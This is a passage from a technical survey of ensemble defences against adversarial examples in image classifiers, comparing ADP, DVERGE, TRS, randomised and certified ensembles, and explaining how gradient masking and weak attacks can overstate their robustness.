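Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, worked with the members' outputs instead of their gradients. Every member should give the correct label the highest score, so their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), makes the members differ only in how they divide the rest of their confidence among the wrong labels. For each member, the trainer deletes the correct label's score and scales the remaining scores into a vector of length 1. These vectors form the columns of a matrix A, and training rewards a high value of

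log det(AᵀA)

The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members, it equals one minus the squared cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose both members give a picture of a cat a score of 0.86 for "cat". If one gives 0.08 to "dog" and 0.06 to "deer", and the other gives 0.06 to "dog" and 0.08 to "deer", the determinant is only 0.08. If the second member instead gives the remaining 0.14 to "frog", the determinant is 1, its maximum. ADP also rewards high entropy in the ensemble's average scores, which discourages overconfidence.

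An attack that lowers every member's score for "cat" may then push the members towards different wrong labels, and "cat" can still have the highest average score. But, as Guo and colleagues point out, ADP acts only on the scores for clean pictures. It doesn't stop one perturbation from lowering the correct label's score in every member.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined ADP along with twelve other published defences, and uses it to illustrate the need for a suitable attack algorithm, run with enough steps and repetitions. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites that work as evidence that ADP ensembles remain highly vulnerable, and its own tests support this. Between 60% and 70% of the perturbations that fooled one member of a three-member ADP ensemble also fooled another. A white-box attack reduced the ensemble's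 accuracy to 9.3% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and to zero at 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

### Training each member on the others' weaknesses

Yang and colleagues measure diversity with something much closer to an attack. Take a picture x of a cat, with label y, and an unrelated picture xₛ of a ship, with label yₛ. The trainer changes the ship picture slightly so that one internal layer of classifier f₁ responds to it almost as it does to the cat:

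x′₁ = the picture z with ‖z − xₛ‖∞ ≤ ε that minimises ‖h₁(z) − h₁(x)‖²

Here h₁ is the output of the chosen layer. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but f₁ should call it a cat. If f₂ also calls it a cat, the two classifiers probably respond to the same fragile patterns. The diversity of the pair is

d(f₁, f₂) = ½ · average of [ L₂(x′₁, y) + L₁(x′₂, y) ]

The average covers random pairs of pictures and random layers. If f₂ gives "cat" a score of 0.9 on the altered ship, its loss for that label is 0.11, which indicates a shared weakness. A score of 0.001 would give a loss of 6.9.

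The trainer can't simply maximise d, because it has no upper limit and training might diverge. Instead, each member i learns to give the altered ships their original label, by minimising

Σ average of Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, yₛ), summed over all other members j

DVERGE resembles adversarial training, except that each member of the ensemble trains on pictures made to fool the others. A member can therefore keep using fragile patterns as long as the others use different ones. Yang and colleagues argue that this is why DVERGE ensembles lose little accuracy on clean pictures.

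The DVERGE experiments used CIFAR-10 and ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks that average their members' confidence scores. Transfer within an ensemble was measured on 1,000 test pictures that all members had labelled correctly, using a 50-step PGD attack with five random starts and a budget of 0.03. In a three-member DVERGE ensemble, only 3–6% of the perturbations that fooled one member fooled another. In an ensemble trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty, more than 80% transferred between one pair of members. A perturbation that transfers is a common perturbation, so that pair still had a large shared weakness despite the penalty.

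The next table gives the accuracy of three-member ensembles. In the black-box test, Yang and colleagues tried 30 transferred attacks on each picture, all built on ordinary ensembles, and counted the picture as correct only if all 30 failed.

| Training | Clean pictures | Black-box, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
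| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 39.8% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |

DVERGE greatly reduced transfer between members, and at a perturbation budget of 0.03 the ensemble withstood about half of the black-box attacks. But an attacker with full access still fooled it almost every time, leaving its accuracy at 2.2%. The transfer test used perturbations built on one member, whereas the white-box attacker can look for one that works on the whole ensemble. The low accuracy doesn't prove that most pictures have a perturbation that fools all three members, because the ensemble averages their outputs, and the average can be wrong when only some members are. A more direct test would count how many members each successful perturbation fools.

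Black-box accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. When the surrogates were ensembles trained with the same method as the target, the accuracy of the three-member DVERGE ensemble fell from 51.0% to 23.8%, and that of the gradient-penalty ensemble fell from 39.8% to 13.8%. So low transfer between the members of one ensemble doesn't prevent transfer from another ensemble trained the same way. An operator who relies on black-box robustness has to keep the training method secret as well as the parameters.

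Adding members made DVERGE ensembles more robust. With eight members, accuracy was 65.0% in the original black-box test and 10.7% against the white-box attack at 0.03. But the average transfer rate between members can obscure a pair with a high rate. In one five-member ensemble, trained with a larger budget for altering images, 79% of the perturbations built on the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those built on the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues do not explain this.

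### Penalising roughness as well as similarity

The theorems in *TRS* imply that low gradient similarity restricts transfer only between smooth classifiers, so the training method in the same paper penalises both. For each pair of members it adds to the ordinary loss

λₐ |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b · max over ‖x̂ − x‖∞ ≤ r of [ ‖∇L₁(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L₂(x̂)‖ ]

The first term pushes the two gradients towards right angles to each other. For the second term, the trainer uses projected gradient descent to search a small neighbourhood of the picture for the point where the two gradients have the greatest total length, then shortens them there. Shorter gradients alone don't guarantee a small smoothness constant β, but the paper cites theory linking the two for common networks.

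The paper compares the full method with two other ensembles. One is trained on the similarity term alone, and the other has a second term that shortens the gradients only at the picture itself. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under white-box attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full budget in the direction of the gradient's signs, while the PGD attack takes 50 smaller steps.

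| Training | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity term only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity and gradient length at the picture | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Full TRS method | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |

The similarity term alone gave no protection against PGD. Even AdaBoost, an old ensemble method with no defence against attack, kept 2.1% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.01. The neighbourhood search raised accuracy at that size from 15.7% to 50.5%.

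It is less clear how much diversity contributes to the full method. The smoothness term shortens each classifier's gradients around a picture, which makes each classifier harder to fool individually, so an ensemble trained for smoothness alone might do nearly as well. The paper reports that both terms are needed for the best results and that the smoothness term contributes slightly more. Isolating the effect of diversity would require comparing ensembles whose members are equally hard to fool individually.

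TRS training also helped against black-box attacks with large budgets. On CIFAR-10, the TRS ensemble kept over 25% accuracy at a budget of 0.06, while every other ensemble tested kept less than 6%. At very small budgets, it did about as well as DVERGE. One would expect this pattern, because TRS makes each member less sensitive throughout a neighbourhood of the picture.

### How gradient masking hides shared weaknesses

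The first row of the table is a clear case of gradient masking. Every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so an ensemble with no accuracy at 0.01 can have none at 0.02 either. Yet its measured accuracy under FGSM was 56.1%, higher than that of the full TRS method. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have concluded that the similarity term worked and that adding a smoothness term made the ensemble worse.

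Masking can also lower the cosine. Suppose the gradient of each of two classifiers is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3. If the private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other, the cosine between the gradients is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. But if the private parts change direction over distances much smaller than the budget, as in the zigzag classifiers, their effects largely cancel, and a step along the shared part may still fool both classifiers.

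Averaging the gradient over slightly different copies of the picture reveals the shared part. With 100 copies whose private parts are independent, the average private part has a length of about 0.3, and the cosine rises to about 0.92. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of averaging against k-Winners-Take-All, a defence for single networks in which each layer passes on only its largest values. Tiny changes to a picture alter which values are largest, so the loss changes erratically and the gradient at any one point is nearly useless. The attack averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations per step. It reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network with this defence to 0.16% on CIFAR-10, where the defence's designers had reported 50.0%.

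Transferred attacks often fail to expose masking, although evaluators commonly use them for that purpose. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claim of 50% accuracy or less. This check is even weaker for an ensemble trained to resist transfer.

An ensemble can also mislead an attack in a way that a single network can't. When an ensemble averages its members' scores for the correct label, p₁ to pₘ, the gradient of its loss is

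Σ (pᵢ / Σpⱼ) ∇Lᵢ

The weights are larger for members that are still confident, but ∇Lᵢ is tiny when pᵢ is close to 1. With two labels, the gradient's size with respect to each member's log-odds is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If one of three members has a score of 0.5 and the other two have 0.9999, the gradient is 2,500 times as large for the first member as for either of the others, so the attack works almost entirely on lowering the first member's score. Yet lowering that score to zero would still leave an average of 0.67, and the ensemble would give the right answer. A short attack may end before it has made any progress on the confident members.

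*MORA* (2022) presents an attack that reweights an ensemble's members to evaluate such defences more reliably. Even without reweighting, running an attack for more steps can greatly reduce accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained DVERGE ensembles on handwritten digits and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 0.2. Accuracy was 37.5% after 10 steps of PGD and 5.8% after 40. It was essentially zero against Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically.

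Some signs of gradient masking can be detected without designing a new attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so accuracy should never be higher under white-box attack than under black-box attack. But Yang and colleagues found that an eight-member ADP ensemble, at a perturbation budget of 0.02, kept 4.9% accuracy under white-box attack and only 0.4% under black-box attack. The white-box attack must have missed perturbations that work, and Yang and colleagues suspect masking.

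### Ensembles of robust members

Diversity training alone therefore protects much better against transferred attacks than against an attacker with full access. To see whether it also helps when each member is already robust, Yang and colleagues added the ordinary adversarial training loss to the DVERGE loss. The table compares this combination with adversarial training alone for each ensemble size.

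| Members and training | Clean pictures | Black-box, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, adversarial | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 48.2% |
| 3, combined | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | 44.1% |
| 8, adversarial | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| 8, combined | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

With three members, the combination had higher clean accuracy than adversarial training alone and did slightly better under both kinds of attack, except against the white-box attack at 0.03, where it was 4.1 points worse. In that test, the combination became less robust as the ensemble grew. Its accuracy fell to 42.2% with five members, and with eight it was 8.1 points below adversarial training alone, which stayed between 48% and 49% at all three sizes.

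Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to how the two losses scale. The DVERGE loss is a sum over all the other members, so it grows with the ensemble while the adversarial loss doesn't. Larger ensembles therefore devote more of their capacity to fragile patterns, which raise clean accuracy but fail under larger perturbations. When they halved the weight on the DVERGE loss for eight members, clean accuracy fell and robustness at larger budgets improved. In this case diversity made the individual members less robust, and it didn't make up for that loss against a white-box attacker with the usual budget.

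Guo and colleagues keep adversarial training for every member and apply a reward like ADP's to the members' answers under attack. In each training step, they use PGD to build a separate adversarial example for each member. They then remove the correct label from each member's scores, rescale the rest, and reward the members for placing their remaining confidence on different wrong labels.

If an attack leaves each of three members with a score of 0.3 for "cat" and 0.6 for a wrong label, the result depends on whether they favour the same wrong label. If all three favour "dog", it averages 0.6 and the ensemble is wrong. If they favour three different labels, each of those averages about 0.21 and "cat" wins with 0.3. But the method trains on a separate perturbation for each member, while the attacker will use a single one against all of them, so training doesn't directly penalise perturbations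 that fool every member.

The next table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of eight-member ResNet-20 ensembles in white-box tests by Guo and colleagues, at a budget of 0.03. Adversarial ADP combines ADP with adversarial training. iGAT, a later method, builds on it and divides the adversarial examples among the members.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps | MORA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
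| ADP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| TRS | 37.5% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| iGAT | 18.1% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| Adversarial ADP | 47.1% | 42.9% | 42.2% |
| Guo and colleagues' method | 53.1% | 48.3% | 47.9% |

The results for the gradient penalty, ADP and DVERGE agree with earlier tests, but those for TRS and iGAT are harder to interpret. The TRS ensemble kept 32.6% accuracy at a budget of 0.03, although *TRS* reports 15.1% at the smaller budget of 0.02. The two experiments must differ in more than the attack, perhaps in the number of members or the training settings. The iGAT ensemble did far worse than the method it was meant to improve, which suggests that its settings may not have suited the test.

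The new method beat adversarial ADP by 5.7 points under AutoAttack, but diversity accounts for little of its lead. When Guo and colleagues trained their ensemble without the diversity reward, it kept 50.8% accuracy under Auto-PGD, compared with 52.0% with the reward and 44.2% for adversarial ADP. The ensemble therefore kept 6.6 points of its 7.8-point lead without the reward. The reward added 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on handwritten digits. This gain was consistent across repeated runs, so it is probably real, though small.

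Computation is another reason for caution, because training eight members adversarially takes about eight times as long as training one. The same computation might produce a better result if used to train a single larger network. The main results in Guo and colleagues don't show whether it would, because they compare ensembles only with other ensembles. Their 47.9% is only slightly above the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the network from Madry and colleagues' work, and far below the current leader's 73.71%. This comparison is rough too, because ResNet-20 is a very small network and eight of them may need less computation than one large one.

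Yang and colleagues trained three-member ensembles on the same hardware, which took 10.5 hours with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training. DVERGE's clean accuracy was 14 points higher, but adversarial training was 22 points more accurate in the black-box test at a budget of 0.03 and 46 points more accurate under white-box attack. DVERGE was ahead in the black-box test only at a budget of 0.01, with 83.2% against 76.3%. It could be the better choice for an operator who faces only weak transferred attacks and cares a good deal about clean accuracy.

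### Picking a member at random

An operator with diverse members can also pick one at random for each picture instead of averaging their scores. This takes less computation, because only one network has to run. An attacker with full access then knows the members but not which one will classify the picture.

Suppose that two classifiers' gradients are at right angles, the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1, and the losses at a picture are

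L₁ = log(1 + exp(t₁ − 0.8))  and  L₂ = log(1 + exp(t₂ − 0.8))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the distances that the perturbation moves the picture along the first and second gradients. Each classifier fails when its distance exceeds 0.8. An attacker can fool either one by using the whole budget along its gradient. No single perturbation can fool both, because even a step halfway between the gradients moves the picture only 0.71 along each. Either classifier alone would always fail on this picture, but a random choice between them fails only half the time.

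This advantage exists only over a narrow range of budgets. Below 0.8 the attacker can't fool either classifier, and above 1.13 the halfway step fools both. If training makes the gradients orthogonal but leaves each classifier easy to fool, a realistic budget will often exceed the upper limit.

The example also shows why evaluators can overrate such ensembles. The natural attack runs PGD on the average of the two losses. That average is 0.65 for the halfway step and 0.58 for a step along one gradient, so the attack settles on the halfway step, which fools neither classifier. The evaluator would record a success for the defence, although the true failure rate is 50%.

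The member-by-member attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* avoids this mistake. It first finds the step that fools one classifier, then adds a push against the other and rescales the result. The combined step fools neither classifier, so the attack discards it and keeps the first step. Using this attack, Dbouk and Shanbhag concluded in 2022 that the randomised ensembles they tested were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network, although PGD had suggested the opposite.

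Under the condition in their 2023 paper, random choice beats the better classifier only if the share of pictures like this one is larger than the difference between the two failure rates. A diverse but weak partner can therefore make a strong classifier worse. If attacks fool one classifier on 30% of pictures and the other on 60%, an even random choice would help only if more than 30% of pictures were of this kind. That is impossible, because an attacker can fool the stronger classifier on every picture of this kind, and can fool it on only 30% of pictures in total. An attacker can fool each DVERGE member separately on nearly every picture, but the low transfer rates don't establish how many pictures are of this kind, because transfer tests can miss perturbations that fool more than one member.

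If the operator can run both classifiers, averaging their outputs can do better than choosing one classifier at random. In the example, the average becomes wrong only when t₁ + t₂ exceeds 1.6, and no permitted step takes the sum above 1.41, so the averaged ensemble never fails on this picture. Averaging does worse than the random choice if one classifier's outputs are ten times as large, because that classifier then dominates the average. Fooling it alone is enough to fool the averaged ensemble, while the random choice still fails only half the time.

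### When diversity enters a proof

All the accuracies reported so far are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. A certified ensemble comes with a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change its answer. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li et al., 2022) shows how gradient diversity enters such a proof.

The argument is similar to the one for a step between two gradients. Let M be the ensemble's confidence margin, the amount by which the correct label's average score exceeds that of a wrong label. Suppose the margins of two members have gradients of length G with cosine c, and the averaged margin is β-smooth. Under an ℓ2 budget ε, no perturbation can make the wrong label win if

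M > εG √((1 + c)/2) + ½βε²

If this holds for every wrong label, the ensemble's answer cannot change. If M is smaller than the first term on the right minus the second, a successful perturbation must exist. The argument is inconclusive between those two values. A wide margin and diverse gradients enlarge the certified budget, while roughness reduces it.

With invented values of M = 2 and G = 4, the largest certified budgets are as follows.

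| β | Identical members (c = 1) | Orthogonal gradients (c = 0) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 35% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 6% |

For a rough ensemble, even orthogonal gradients add very little. An ordinary network also has no useful known value of β, so the proof can't be applied to the network directly. The solution is randomised smoothing, where the ensemble classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and averages the results. Averaging limits how quickly the final scores can change, and the limit depends on the noise, not on the details of the networks.

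Yang, Li and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles certified in this way were only marginally better than a single network. They then trained the members for diverse gradients and wide margins, which improved the certified results on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the certificate applies to the ensemble's combined answer and doesn't show that the members fail on different perturbations. In the table, two identical members have a certified budget of 0.47 when β is 1, although they share every weakness.
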